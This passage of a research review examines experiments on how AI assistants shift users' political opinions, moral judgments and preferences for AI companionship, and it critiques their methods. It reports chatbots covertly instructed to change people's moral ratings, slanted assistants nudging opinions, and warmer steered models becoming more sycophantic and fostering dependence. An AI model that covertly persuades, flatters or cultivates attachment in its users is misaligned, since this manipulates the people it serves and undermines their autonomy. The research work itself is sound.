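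These figures are changes from each group's own first budget, so they include whatever people would have changed after talking to a neutral chatbot. When the researchers compared the Democrats' changes with those of Democrats who had used the neutral version, the shifts were statistically significant for education and veterans but not for welfare and public safety. In the same comparison for Republicans, the shifts for education and public safety were significant. The slant therefore influenced the budgets, but the raw percentages may not show by how much.

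The other task concerned obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. On topics that conservatives tend to support, Democrats shifted towards their chatbot's slant, whether liberal or conservative, and Republicans shifted away from the conservative position after talking to the liberal chatbot. On topics that liberals tend to support, the conservative chatbot reduced support in both parties compared with the neutral one, while the liberal chatbot made no detectable difference.

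Fisher and colleagues attribute the missing liberal effect to the control group. On those topics, the neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction, leaving the liberal chatbot little room to add more. If that is right, comparing against the control group understates how far the liberal chatbot moved people from their starting point. It also overstates how far the conservative chatbot moved them, because part of the gap comes from the control group moving the other way. Another group that read nothing, or looked the topic up in an encyclopaedia, would have helped to separate the chatbot's influence from the effect of learning what the topic was.

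In Fisher's experiment, about 54% of people who used a slanted chatbot recognised the slant, and the researchers found no sign that recognising it made them less influenced. Warnings also failed to protect people in the autocomplete experiments, which are stronger evidence because Williams-Ceci and colleagues chose when to warn people. The people who spotted the slant in Fisher's experiment may have differed from the rest in other ways, or may have seen a more blatant version of it. The groups were also so small that the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. People who said they knew more than average about AI were somewhat less influenced on a few measures, but this too is only a correlation.

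### Models told to persuade

The largest effects come from models explicitly told to change people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK rate their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, talk by text to an AI or a human persuader, and then rate their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

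The AI models moved people about 13 points further towards the position than the control conversation did. Randomly chosen members of the public achieved 4.7 points, professional fundraisers 6.9, and elite competitive debaters 8.3. The debaters had spent about eight hours researching the issues and could earn up to £1,000 for coming first. After coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, they reached 9.7 points, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

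The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut fact-checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%, and participants mostly couldn't tell when a claim was false. Because the limit changed the length and pace of the messages as well as the number of claims, these results don't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people.

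Earlier experiments showed that the direction of influence depends on what researchers ask the model to do. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand used dialogues with AI to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and in 2026 Costello and colleagues showed that language models could also persuade people to believe them. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Lin and colleagues used similar dialogues to shift voters' preferences.

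In a separate experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues let people donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after the conversation. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a control conversation, and professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. Unlike a survey answer, a donation made only to please the researchers would have cost participants money, though the sums were small enough that some might have donated for that reason.

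### What remains weeks or months later

A change of opinion that fades within hours is unlikely to affect the ratings a person gives next month. Neither the autocomplete experiments nor Fisher and colleagues tested whether the changes they found persisted. Hackenburg's group tested for persistence in an earlier paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). People talked to GPT-4o about UK politics for an average of nine minutes, and a month later between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. Costello, Pennycook and Rand followed up their conspiracy experiment after two months and called the reduction in belief durable.

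In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants, about two-thirds of those in their comparison of AI and human persuaders, after five to ten months (median ten). Among the conversations they could follow up, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The researchers detected no remaining effect on donations after four and a half months. They had preregistered the original experiments but not this follow-up.

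If people lost 60% of the effect every month, almost none would be left after five months, let alone ten. The two sets of results therefore suggest that most of an opinion shift fades quickly while a small remainder lasts much longer. This is only a rough inference, because the results come from different experiments with different models.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as demand effects, in which people tell researchers what they want to hear. This is a good argument that the 1.9 points that survived were real changes of opinion. It is weaker support for the other 11 points, since a demand effect would also disappear once people had forgotten the conversation. The comparison between human and AI persuaders is some evidence against a demand effect even in the immediate results, because both openly argued for the same positions, and politeness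 towards the researchers would not easily explain why the AI did better.

By contrast, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a chatbot's effect persisted for two weeks and even grew. The researchers asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9, including a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. After rating each act, participants spent five minutes with a chatbot and then rated the act again. In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating without saying so. In the other four, it chatted about topics such as whether dogs or cats make better pets. Forty-seven of the participants rated the acts once more after 14 to 16 days.

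| Average immorality rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Unrelated conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The apparent growth is not reliable, because the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant. Whether the shift persisted is harder to judge, because the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, arguing for a lower rating if their first was above 5 and a higher one if it was below 5. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway, which statisticians call regression to the mean. For example, someone who rates an act 8 on a day when she feels unusually severe will probably give it a lower rating next time.

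The control group's average change does not correct for this. Suppose a person's settled rating for every act is 5, but on the first day she happens to give 7 to some acts and 3 to others. Two weeks later, she gives 5 to all of them. In the control group, the falls and rises cancel, so the average change is zero. In the persuasion group, each rating has moved two points in the direction the chatbot argued for, so the chatbot appears to have succeeded every time.

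Teng and colleagues recognised the danger and, in a supplementary analysis, separated control acts with initial ratings above 5 from those with initial ratings below 5. Within the first session, ratings changed after persuasion but not after unrelated conversations, so the evidence for an immediate effect is fairly strong. Between the end of that session and the follow-up, control ratings that had started high fell significantly, while ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed the same. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted.

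But the comparison starts after the conversation with the chatbot. If the chatbot lowered high ratings by half a point at once, and time alone lowered the others by half a point over the next two weeks, both groups would end up in the same place. The chatbot would have had no lasting effect, and the supplementary analysis would look just as it does. A better test would compare the full change from the first rating to the last among acts with similar first ratings, but Teng and colleagues do not report one. A future experiment could avoid the problem by choosing at random whether the chatbot pushes a rating up or down, regardless of the first rating.

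We also can't tell from a comparison with unrelated conversations what five minutes of thinking about the act would have done without any persuasion. Teng and colleagues have no direct evidence that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, and infer it from participants finding the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Despite the paper's title, people who change their rating of a rude husband or a biased judge may not have changed their values. Participants' views of how severely to punish the same acts changed much less consistently.

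### From these experiments to an ordinary assistant

These experiments are better evidence of what slanted assistants can do than of what current assistants typically do. People using an assistant at home don't give it hidden instructions to favour one side of an issue, as researchers did with standardised testing. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately used a strong slant to see what such a system could do, and independent raters judged that 86% of its complete suggested sentences took the intended side. An assistant that leans slightly one way, or in different directions on different days, would probably have a smaller average effect.

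The topics may also have made persuasion easier. Fisher and colleagues chose issues that few people had thought about, and 81% of their participants' first messages asked what the topic was. Someone with no opinion on covenant marriage has nothing to defend, and she may construct her answer on the spot when asked afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues let the debaters choose the policy positions they expected to argue best, and everyone else, including the AI, argued for the same ones. This was fair to the debaters, but it could make the AI look more persuasive than it would be on an average issue. Weak opinions cannot explain all the shifts, however, because Williams-Ceci and colleagues found them on well-known controversies such as the death penalty.

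Participants also had little choice about the subject, and they were paid for their attention. A typical conversation with a persuader in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments lasted 14 minutes, which the researchers acknowledge would be hard to reproduce outside a paid study. An ordinary user might ask one question about a tax proposal, read half the answer and return to her work. But she may do something similar every day, and the effect of many small exposures is a separate question.

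There is less evidence about assistants without such instructions. The neutral chatbot in Fisher's experiment shifted people's views on some issues, but it was not quite an ordinary assistant, because the researchers had instructed it to be neutral and it declined to take a position on 76% of the questions in a political test. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two more direct studies. Potter and colleagues (2024) examined language models' own political leanings and their influence on voters, and Yousefi and Madsen studied chatbots that nobody had prompted to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret these as showing that everyday exchanges with general-purpose chatbots can shift political views, but this does not establish that the shifts are close to 13 points.

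An assistant could plausibly have some influence on users without being instructed to persuade them. If persuasion depends on the number of claims, an ordinary assistant can already supply many, because it can produce long, factual answers almost instantly. Usually nothing leads it to put them all on one side, and the opposing arguments in a balanced answer might roughly cancel. But an answer that listed six benefits of a policy and two drawbacks might still persuade, even if every claim were true and the company had never intended to favour the policy.

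An ordinary assistant may also push different users in different directions, which makes its influence easier to miss. In all the experiments above, researchers gave the model a target and measured movement towards it. Suppose instead that an assistant tends to agree with each user. Supporters' average rating of a policy might rise from 65 to 70 out of 100, while opponents' average falls from 35 to 30. If the two groups are equal in size, the overall average stays at 50, and a trial that compares only overall averages would find no effect. To detect the effect, researchers would need to record each person's initial rating and then check whether supporters and opponents moved further apart than similar people in a control group.

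## Measuring the effect of weeks of repeated use

Using an assistant every day could change people more or less than a single conversation does. People may habituate, meaning that their response to a repeated stimulus weakens, so a warm reply that pleased them in the first week hardly registers in the third. But small effects may also accumulate. Suppose each daily conversation moves a person's answer by 1 point on a 100-point scale, and a tenth of the accumulated shift fades before the next conversation. Most experiments would miss the 1-point shift after one conversation, but after 28 conversations the shift would be about 9.5 points. It could never exceed 10 points, because at that level the daily loss equals the daily gain. If half of the shift faded each day, the limit would be 2 points. We therefore can't infer the effect of a month's use from a single-session experiment unless we also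 know how fast the effect fades and whether people habituate.

Daily use may also change what people want from AI itself. Someone who talks to an assistant every evening learns what it is like to confide in it and may come to miss it. The experiments on fracking and the death penalty could not detect such a change because the researchers did not ask participants whom they wanted to talk to next.

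### Five minutes with a listener

Shi and colleagues asked participants about their preferences before and after short conversations. In two experiments, participants recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI companion or another participant. The researchers then assigned them to five minutes of text chat with one or the other, regardless of their choice. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o in one experiment and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and human and AI listeners had the same instructions to be supportive. Afterwards, participants said whether they would prefer an AI companion or a human stranger next time.

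Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose the AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The paper's counts of what people had chosen before the conversation suggest that five minutes with an AI did not win over a quarter of the participants, as this difference might imply.

| Conversation partner | Chose AI before | Chose AI after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (529 people) | 67.7% | 70.1% | +2.4 points |
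| Human (415 people) | 62.2% | 45.5% | −16.7 points |

Most of the gap comes from people who talked to a human and then wanted another human. The AI group barely moved.

The changes within each row are only a rough guide, because the two questions differed. The first offered "another participant" and the second a "human stranger", which may sound less inviting, so the wording could have pushed both groups towards the AI. Comparing the groups avoids this problem, since both answered the same questions. Subtracting the 5.5-point difference in their initial choices leaves a gap of about 19 points. But without a third group who talked to nobody, we can't tell how much of that gap came from talking to the AI and how much from talking to a human.

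Assignment to the two groups was also not fully random. If no human partner was available within three minutes, the software moved the participant to the AI condition. A technical error late in the first experiment sent a batch of people to the AI, and the researchers rebalanced the groups by discarding some participants and recruiting others. Exclusions for lost partners, technical trouble and very short chats removed about 23% of people from the human condition (counting listeners) and 11% from the AI condition. Shi and colleagues report that the results were much the same when they put back everyone who had had a conversation.

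Participants seem to have changed their choices partly because they learned what talking to an AI or a human was like. On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to an AI rated it 1.07 points more supportive and 0.52 points less judgmental than they had expected. People who had talked to a human rated humans 1.23 points less judgmental than they had expected, but no more supportive. Someone who avoids strangers for fear of being judged and then meets a kind one has corrected a belief, which Carroll and colleagues would hesitate to call a change of preference.

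Shi and colleagues name two further weaknesses, both of which a longer trial could help with. People made the second choice right after the conversation, when it was fresh in their minds. Also, those who had asked for a human and received an AI might have answered strategically, asking for the opposite of what they wanted in the hope of getting it.

### Twenty-eight days of ChatGPT

For the longer trial, the researchers worked with OpenAI and asked people to use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. A daily prompt on a personal topic might ask for help reflecting on what the participant was grateful for, while a non-personal one might suggest discussing how historical events shaped modern technology. They also assigned participants to communicate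 with ChatGPT by text or in one of two voice styles.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had already reported this trial's loneliness and dependence results in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Both papers analyze the same 981 people, so they count as one piece of evidence. Participants spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, just above the minimum.

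At the start and end of the study, participants marked whom they would choose for "venting/talking about personal issues". The options were a chatbot, a human online, a human in person and no preference, and participants could pick more than one.

| Daily topic | Chose a chatbot, day 1 → day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 → day 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
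| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Preference for a chatbot rose by 11.6 points in the personal group and fell by 1.2 in the non-personal group, so the estimated effect of the topic is 11.6 + 1.2 = 12.8 points. A rough error range for this estimate, based on the variation across the whole trial and assuming groups of equal size, is about 5 to 21 points. The same calculation gives a fall of 8.8 points in the share choosing a human.

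Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the 12.8 points measure the effect of discussing personal matters with it rather than other matters. Any effect that a month of daily chat had on both groups equally would not appear in this difference. The non-personal group barely changed, which suggests that familiarity alone had little effect, though Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the season could have influenced changes over the month. A group that wrote about the personal prompts in a diary would also have helped, because a month of daily reflection might change whom people want to talk to even without a chatbot's replies.

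The free-choice group came closest to ordinary use. An automated classifier labelled only 9.6% of its conversations as emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group. Yet preference for a chatbot rose by 9.5 points in the free-choice group, almost as much as in the personal group. Perhaps a few conversations at times people choose affect preferences more than many scheduled ones, but the researchers did not design the trial to test that.

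### Unequal groups and missing people

On the first day, 31.6% of the personal group already chose a chatbot, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. Random assignment should have made these figures similar. If the groups were about the same size, chance would produce a gap that wide only about once in a thousand trials.

Dropout is a likely explanation. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people and analysed 981, or 39%. They removed 644 for missing daily tasks, 535 for missing the first or last survey, 101 for using the chatbot too little, and the rest for less common reasons. They had preregistered their exclusion rules, which prevents researchers from choosing exclusions to suit the result but doesn't keep the groups comparable. People who disliked telling a machine about their lives had more reason to skip the tasks if they had been assigned personal topics. If they dropped out, the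 remaining personal group would seem to like chatbots more from the first day, and might also be more likely to grow to like them further.

Shi and colleagues adjusted for each person's first answer and found that the odds of choosing a chatbot at the end were about three times as high after personal topics as after non-personal ones (95% confidence interval 2.09 to 4.38). Tripling the odds would raise a 20% chance of choosing a chatbot to about 43%, a much bigger effect than 12.8 points. The adjustment treats people who gave the same first answer as alike, but a single yes or no is a noisy measure. Among people who first said no, those in the personal group may still have been more open to chatbots. The 12.8 points are the more cautious figure, though they could be wrong in either direction. If the gap on the first day was partly due to chance variation in that day's answers, it would have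 shrunk by itself, and 12.8 would be an underestimate.

An analysis of everyone who answered both surveys, however many daily tasks they skipped, would be useful because it would keep more people in their randomly assigned groups.

The outcome is also only a stated preference, which a demand effect could have inflated. After 28 days of discussing her feelings with ChatGPT as instructed, a participant can easily guess why the researchers are asking whom she would talk to about personal issues.

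A more tentative finding is that participants whose ChatGPT more often validated their feelings, expressed affection or showed empathy were more likely to choose a chatbot at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their first answer and their topic. Each increase of one standard deviation in validation was associated with roughly double the odds. But a participant who is warming to the assistant may tell it more about her troubles and so receive more sympathy. Because the researchers did not vary the assistant's sympathy at random, they can't tell whether it caused the shift or followed from it.

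Wanting to take personal matters to a chatbot is also different from depending on it. In the same trial, after adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that the personal group ended slightly less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT than the free-choice group, but slightly lonelier. Both differences were a few hundredths of a point on scales that ran from 1 to 4 or 5.

### A dial for warmth

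Researchers can test whether the assistant's manner matters by setting it themselves. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this in a four-week UK trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They studied relationship-seeking behaviour, in which an assistant presents itself as a social companion, for instance by joking, claiming to have feelings or talking about itself.

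A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers that transform them one after another. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer. If the activations are h and the vector is v, the model continues with

h + λv,

where λ is a number that sets the strength. Kirk and colleagues trained their vector on some 16,000 pairs of replies, one of each pair relationship-seeking and the other not. They adjusted it until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made that reply less likely. They then applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, at five strengths: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 1 the model was at its most sociable, at −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual.

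Written instructions could have produced similar behavior, but users can get a model to depart from its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models that relied on instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points.

Turning up the dial made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, a somewhat wider range of strengths than participants experienced. Some of the apparent effect of companionship may therefore come from the model agreeing with participants.

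The researchers recruited 2,028 people, representative of UK adults by age, gender and race. They randomly assigned each person to one of the five strengths, to either emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and to a model with or without a memory of earlier conversations. Participants talked to their assigned model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 1,820 reached the last session. Dropout did not differ between the groups, which makes the trial much stronger on this point than the ChatGPT one. The trial mainly compares the warm models (positive strengths) with the cool ones (negative strengths).

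### Liking fades

After every conversation, participants rated how engaging the model was, from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the warm models 11 points higher than the cool ones. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points.

Habituation explains only part of the narrowing between warm and cool models. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cool models rose by 0.19 per session, or a little more than 3. So about half of the narrowing came from people growing to like an assistant that had seemed dull at first. On average, participants found warm and cool models equally helpful, and this did not change over the month.

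A study of only one session would have overestimated people's preference for a warm assistant by a factor of nearly three. This matters to developers who train on ratings of brief conversations.

### Wanting and liking

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to seek it out). The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel compelled to play a machine he no longer enjoys. Kirk and colleagues suspected that a companionable assistant might mildly separate the two in a similar way. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the model, and wanting by separation distress, a weekly rating of the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

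Averaged over the month, separation distress was 6.0 points higher with warm models than with cool ones. It also rose in every group, by 1.9 points a week, and somewhat faster with warmer models. People's sense that the AI understood them declined over the same period. This fits the idea that wanting can grow as liking fades, but the researchers note that the final week, when the conversations ended for good, drove the rise in distress. The ending could have made participants report more sadness even if they were no more attached than before.

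The trial also classified participants by whether each measure rose or fell over the month. For 23.0% of them, wanting rose while liking fell, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues call a signal of dependency formation. Across all participants, wanting rose for about 68% and liking fell for about 41%. If these changes were independent, we would expect about 28% of participants (0.68 × 0.41) to show both. The observed share is lower, so wanting and liking tended to move together. The classification also uses only the direction of change, so the dependency group can include people whose ratings hardly moved.

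The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. About one more person in 23 showed this pattern with a warm model than with a cool one. The difference was about one in 11 between people who discussed emotional topics with a warm model and people who debated policy with a cool one.

To get a measure that did not rely on ratings, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or leave at once. Participants were on a fixed wage, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. Forty-four per cent said goodbye, and they had reported far more separation distress than those who left. But warm models did not produce significantly more goodbyes than cool ones overall, partly because the coldest model also received many. The choices therefore only partly support the survey answers.

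### What people want next

The researchers also asked how likely people were to seek AI companionship in the future. After four weeks, those who had used warm models scored 5.8 points higher out of 100 than those who had used cool ones, adjusted for their answers before the trial (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5). Discussing emotional topics raised the score by 7.5 points compared with debating policy. The ChatGPT trial, run in a different country with a different model, also found that discussing personal matters with an AI makes people more inclined to go to one.

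People with warm models were also more inclined to believe that AI assistants are really conscious, by 4.9 points out of 100, although most participants still thought they were not. The researchers asked about this only at the end, so they cannot say how much anyone's belief changed, but random assignment makes the difference between the groups a fair estimate of the effect. This effect complicates the result on companionship, since some people may have come to want an AI companion because they now believe that it feels something.

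At least one effect took less than a month to appear. Participants with warm models saw the AI as more like a friend and less like a tool, by 14.5 points. This gap had formed by the end of the first week and then held steady.

### Was it the repetition?

To test whether repetition mattered, Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which 1,506 other people had one session with the AI and then answered a survey about a month later. In this group, warm models raised interest in future companionship by 1.3 points and belief in AI consciousness by 0.9, but neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers conclude that it takes repeated interactions to change people's beliefs about AI in general.

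This conclusion is stronger than the design supports, because the two trials differed in timing as well as in the number of sessions. The daily users answered at the end of their last session, while those who had only one session answered after a month without the AI, when any effect could have faded. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of an effect remained after a month. If the same share of a 5.8-point effect remained, it would be about 2.3 points, close to the 1.3 that the researchers found. A better test would be to question both groups right after their last session and again a month later.

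Researchers also did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other. Both trials drew on the same pool of volunteers, but people who agree to talk to an AI every weekday for a month may differ from those who sign up for one session and a follow-up. Such differences could affect comparisons between the trials, such as the finding that the odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one session. The comparisons of warm with cool models, and of emotional with political topics, are trustworthy because they rely on random assignment within each trial.

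In the four-week trial, warm models had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, even though people came to want more of them. Participants who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with participants in the single-session trial, the emotional group had not declined and the policy group had improved, which would mean that emotional conversations failed to help rather than caused harm. But this interpretation depends on comparing the two trials, and participants were not randomised between them.

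### More warmth is not always more appealing

The researchers tested five strengths, so they could plot a dose curve, which shows how a response changes with the strength. Engagingness, attachment and the wish for future companionship peaked at a strength of around 0.5 and then declined. The most sociable model put some people off, perhaps because claims of lived experience sound wrong from a machine. Belief in AI consciousness kept rising as the strength increased.

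The peak may be close to where commercial assistants already are. Kirk and colleagues used another AI model to score the replies of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that the median model from 2025 corresponded to a strength of 0.28. Relationship-seeking had been increasing by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. If the curve holds for other models, developers who made their assistants a little warmer would have increased users' attachment. However, the curve is fitted to only five strengths of one model, so the position of its peak is approximate. Models released since may lie on either side of it.

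### Five days of advice

Many assistants now remember earlier conversations. This memory made little difference in the UK trial, although participants whose AI had it came to see the AI as slightly more of a friend. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a shorter trial by a Google DeepMind team that focused on personalisation. For 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days, 992 people talked with an AI about their relationships. One group's AI had no information about them, another's received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third's received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire.

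Over the five days, participants in all three groups came to feel closer to the AI, find it more competent and useful, and be more willing to take its advice. Closeness rose by 0.15 points per session, or 0.6 points from the first day to the last, and it rose no faster with personalisation than without. Akbulut and colleagues attribute these changes to repeated exposure.

The trial randomly assigned these forms of personalisation, so it shows that they added little to closeness, but it doesn't show that repetition caused the increase, because everyone had all five sessions. The topic also changed daily, and the list runs from the foundations of a healthy relationship on the first day to planning a difficult conversation on the fifth. If everyone followed that order, the topics may have caused some of the growing intimacy. The analysis also covers only people who completed the week, so it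 leaves out anyone who came to feel less close to the AI and quit.

The increase in closeness is compatible with Kirk and colleagues' finding that their participants felt less and less understood, although the two results seem to conflict. Kirk's group asked about understanding once a week, so it would have missed a rise in the first few days followed by a decline. The two studies also used different models and asked different questions.

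Participants in the DeepMind trial also came to see several uses of chatbots as more acceptable. Their approval of sharing intimate information with a chatbot rose by 0.74 points, of seeking care or friendship from one by almost half a point each, and of asking one for advice by only 0.17 points. Personalisation did not strengthen any of these shifts, and both personalised groups ended up approving slightly less of seeking advice from chatbots than the group without personalisation.

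The researchers also report that people became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice, except in the group whose AI had the questionnaire profile. They suggest that an AI using a questionnaire feels obviously mechanical, so people don't treat it as a substitute for a friend, but this is a guess made after the fact. The difference between this group and the one without personalisation was statistically significant for experts but not for friends. The study also had no group that spent the week without AI, so we can't know how comfort would have changed anyway.

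Still, more than one study has found a decline in the appeal of human company. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a separate three-week study with a representative sample of Americans. By the end, people who used a sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real-world interactions. In the ChatGPT trial, the share of participants choosing a human for personal issues fell most among those who had discussed personal topics.

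In the UK, ChatGPT and DeepMind trials, the researchers set a daily schedule, and participants had reason to keep to it even if they had lost interest. Kirk and colleagues, for example, paid £12 an hour plus a bonus for each completed week. Outside a trial, people can use a chatbot as much as they like or stop when they tire of it. The trials may therefore overstate the change in people who would have stopped using the assistant and understate it in those who would have used it most.

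## Looking for change in ordinary use

Researchers can repeatedly survey people who have used an assistant for years, or analyse their conversations, to look for changes too slow or too rare to show up in a four-week experiment. But because these people were not randomly assigned to use the assistant, researchers have to work out whether it changed them or attracted people who were already different.

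### How heavy users differ from light ones

*People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, a news article, describes a survey in which people who used chatbots mainly for companionship tended to have lower well-being (a correlation of −0.47). This could be either because chatbots made people unhappy or because unhappy people sought out chatbots. Surveys of preferences have the same problem. If daily users of ChatGPT are keener on AI companionship than occasional users, they may have been keener before they first used ChatGPT.

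One remedy is to compare each user with similar people who don't use the product. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study that did this with Reddit posts. Posts by people who used Replika, a companion chatbot, contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of the comparison groups. But researchers can match people only on what they can observe. In interviews, users of AI companions often said they had turned to one during loneliness, grief or a relationship breakdown. If two people wrote similar posts until one of them lost her partner and installed Replika in the same week, her posts would then become sadder than the other person's even if the chatbot was helping her.

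Researchers can also run a panel, in which they question the same people several times. Comparing each person's answers over time removes the effect of anything about them that stays constant, but not of whatever else changed in the meantime. Companies keep replacing their models, so a user who asks for shorter answers in 2025 may want the same length as she did in 2023 and be reacting to a wordier assistant. She will also have read and heard more about AI, and a panel has no randomly assigned control group to show how much difference that made.

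### A year of loneliness surveys

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn followed a panel of adults for a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the 2,149 participants lived in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia, and that 979 of them completed all four surveys, which were four months apart. Each survey asked how often they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as companionship or advice on life decisions, and how emotionally isolated they had felt. Between 26% and 30% reported some social use in any given survey. The study measured a feeling and a behaviour rather than preferences, but it shows how researchers try to establish which of two things came first.

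The usual tool is a cross-lagged model, which predicts each measure from the earlier values of both. In its simplest form, it consists of two equations:

loneliness now = a + b × earlier loneliness + c × earlier chatbot use + error

chatbot use now = d + e × earlier chatbot use + f × earlier loneliness + error

Both c and f can be positive at once. A positive c means that, among people who were equally lonely in one survey, those who used chatbots more were lonelier in the next. A positive f means that, among people who had used chatbots equally, the lonelier ones went on to use them more.

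Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways and got different results. When they used the single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased isolation later. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, chatbot use did not significantly predict a later decline. With either measure, people who felt more isolated or less connected tended to use chatbots more four months later.

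A cross-lagged model can show a spurious effect if something else influences both measures. Folk and Dunn therefore asked about major life events, including relocations, break-ups and new relationships. None of these predicted an increase in chatbot use, so they are less likely to explain the result. However, the researchers could not ask about everything that might make someone lonely.

Measurement error can also create a false effect. Suppose that chatbots have no effect on loneliness, nobody's loneliness changes, and lonelier people use chatbots somewhat more (a correlation of 0.3). If half of the variation in loneliness scores is error, a person's first score is only a rough measure of how lonely they are. Their chatbot use gives more information about their loneliness, so it helps predict their second score even after accounting for the first. Each additional standard deviation of chatbot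 use would then appear to add about 0.11 standard deviations of loneliness. If only a tenth of the variation were error, the false effect would be about 0.03.

This could explain why Folk and Dunn's measures disagreed, since a single question usually contains more error than a broader measure. Comparing each person with her own average would remove constant differences between people, but the false effect could return if loneliness rose and fell slowly over several months. The measures might also have disagreed because chatbots make people feel emotionally isolated well before their wider social connections weaken, in which case the broader measure would miss a real effect.

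Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. According to Adevărul's *Singurătatea nu se tratează cu AI*, Folk told the news site 404 Media that changes in chatbot use seem to have only a small effect on loneliness. Randomised experiments don't settle the question either. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a two-week trial with 296 students, on which Dunn was senior author. A supportive chatbot reduced loneliness no more than a daily one-sentence journal entry did, but it didn't make students lonelier. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, found that ChatGPT users who gave up AI assistants for 14 days became slightly less lonely than those who gave them up for one day. Most of those users relied on AI mainly for productivity, so the benefit may have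 come from asking other people for help instead.

The panel's most consistent finding is that people who feel lonely or disconnected later use chatbots more. This is a reason to distrust simple comparisons between heavy and light users.

### The same people two years apart

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people how they wanted an AI to behave, a question missing from Folk and Dunn's panel. In November 2023, 1,500 people rated AI replies for the PRISM dataset, and each wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave. In September 2025, the researchers brought back 530 of them, who were born in 52 countries and lived in 32. Nearly half lived in the UK or the US.

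The participants' use of AI had changed a great deal:

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Used language models daily | 5.3% | 32.3% |
| Had never used one | 19.4% | 2.1% |
| Called themselves "very familiar" with them | 25.3% | 49.4% |

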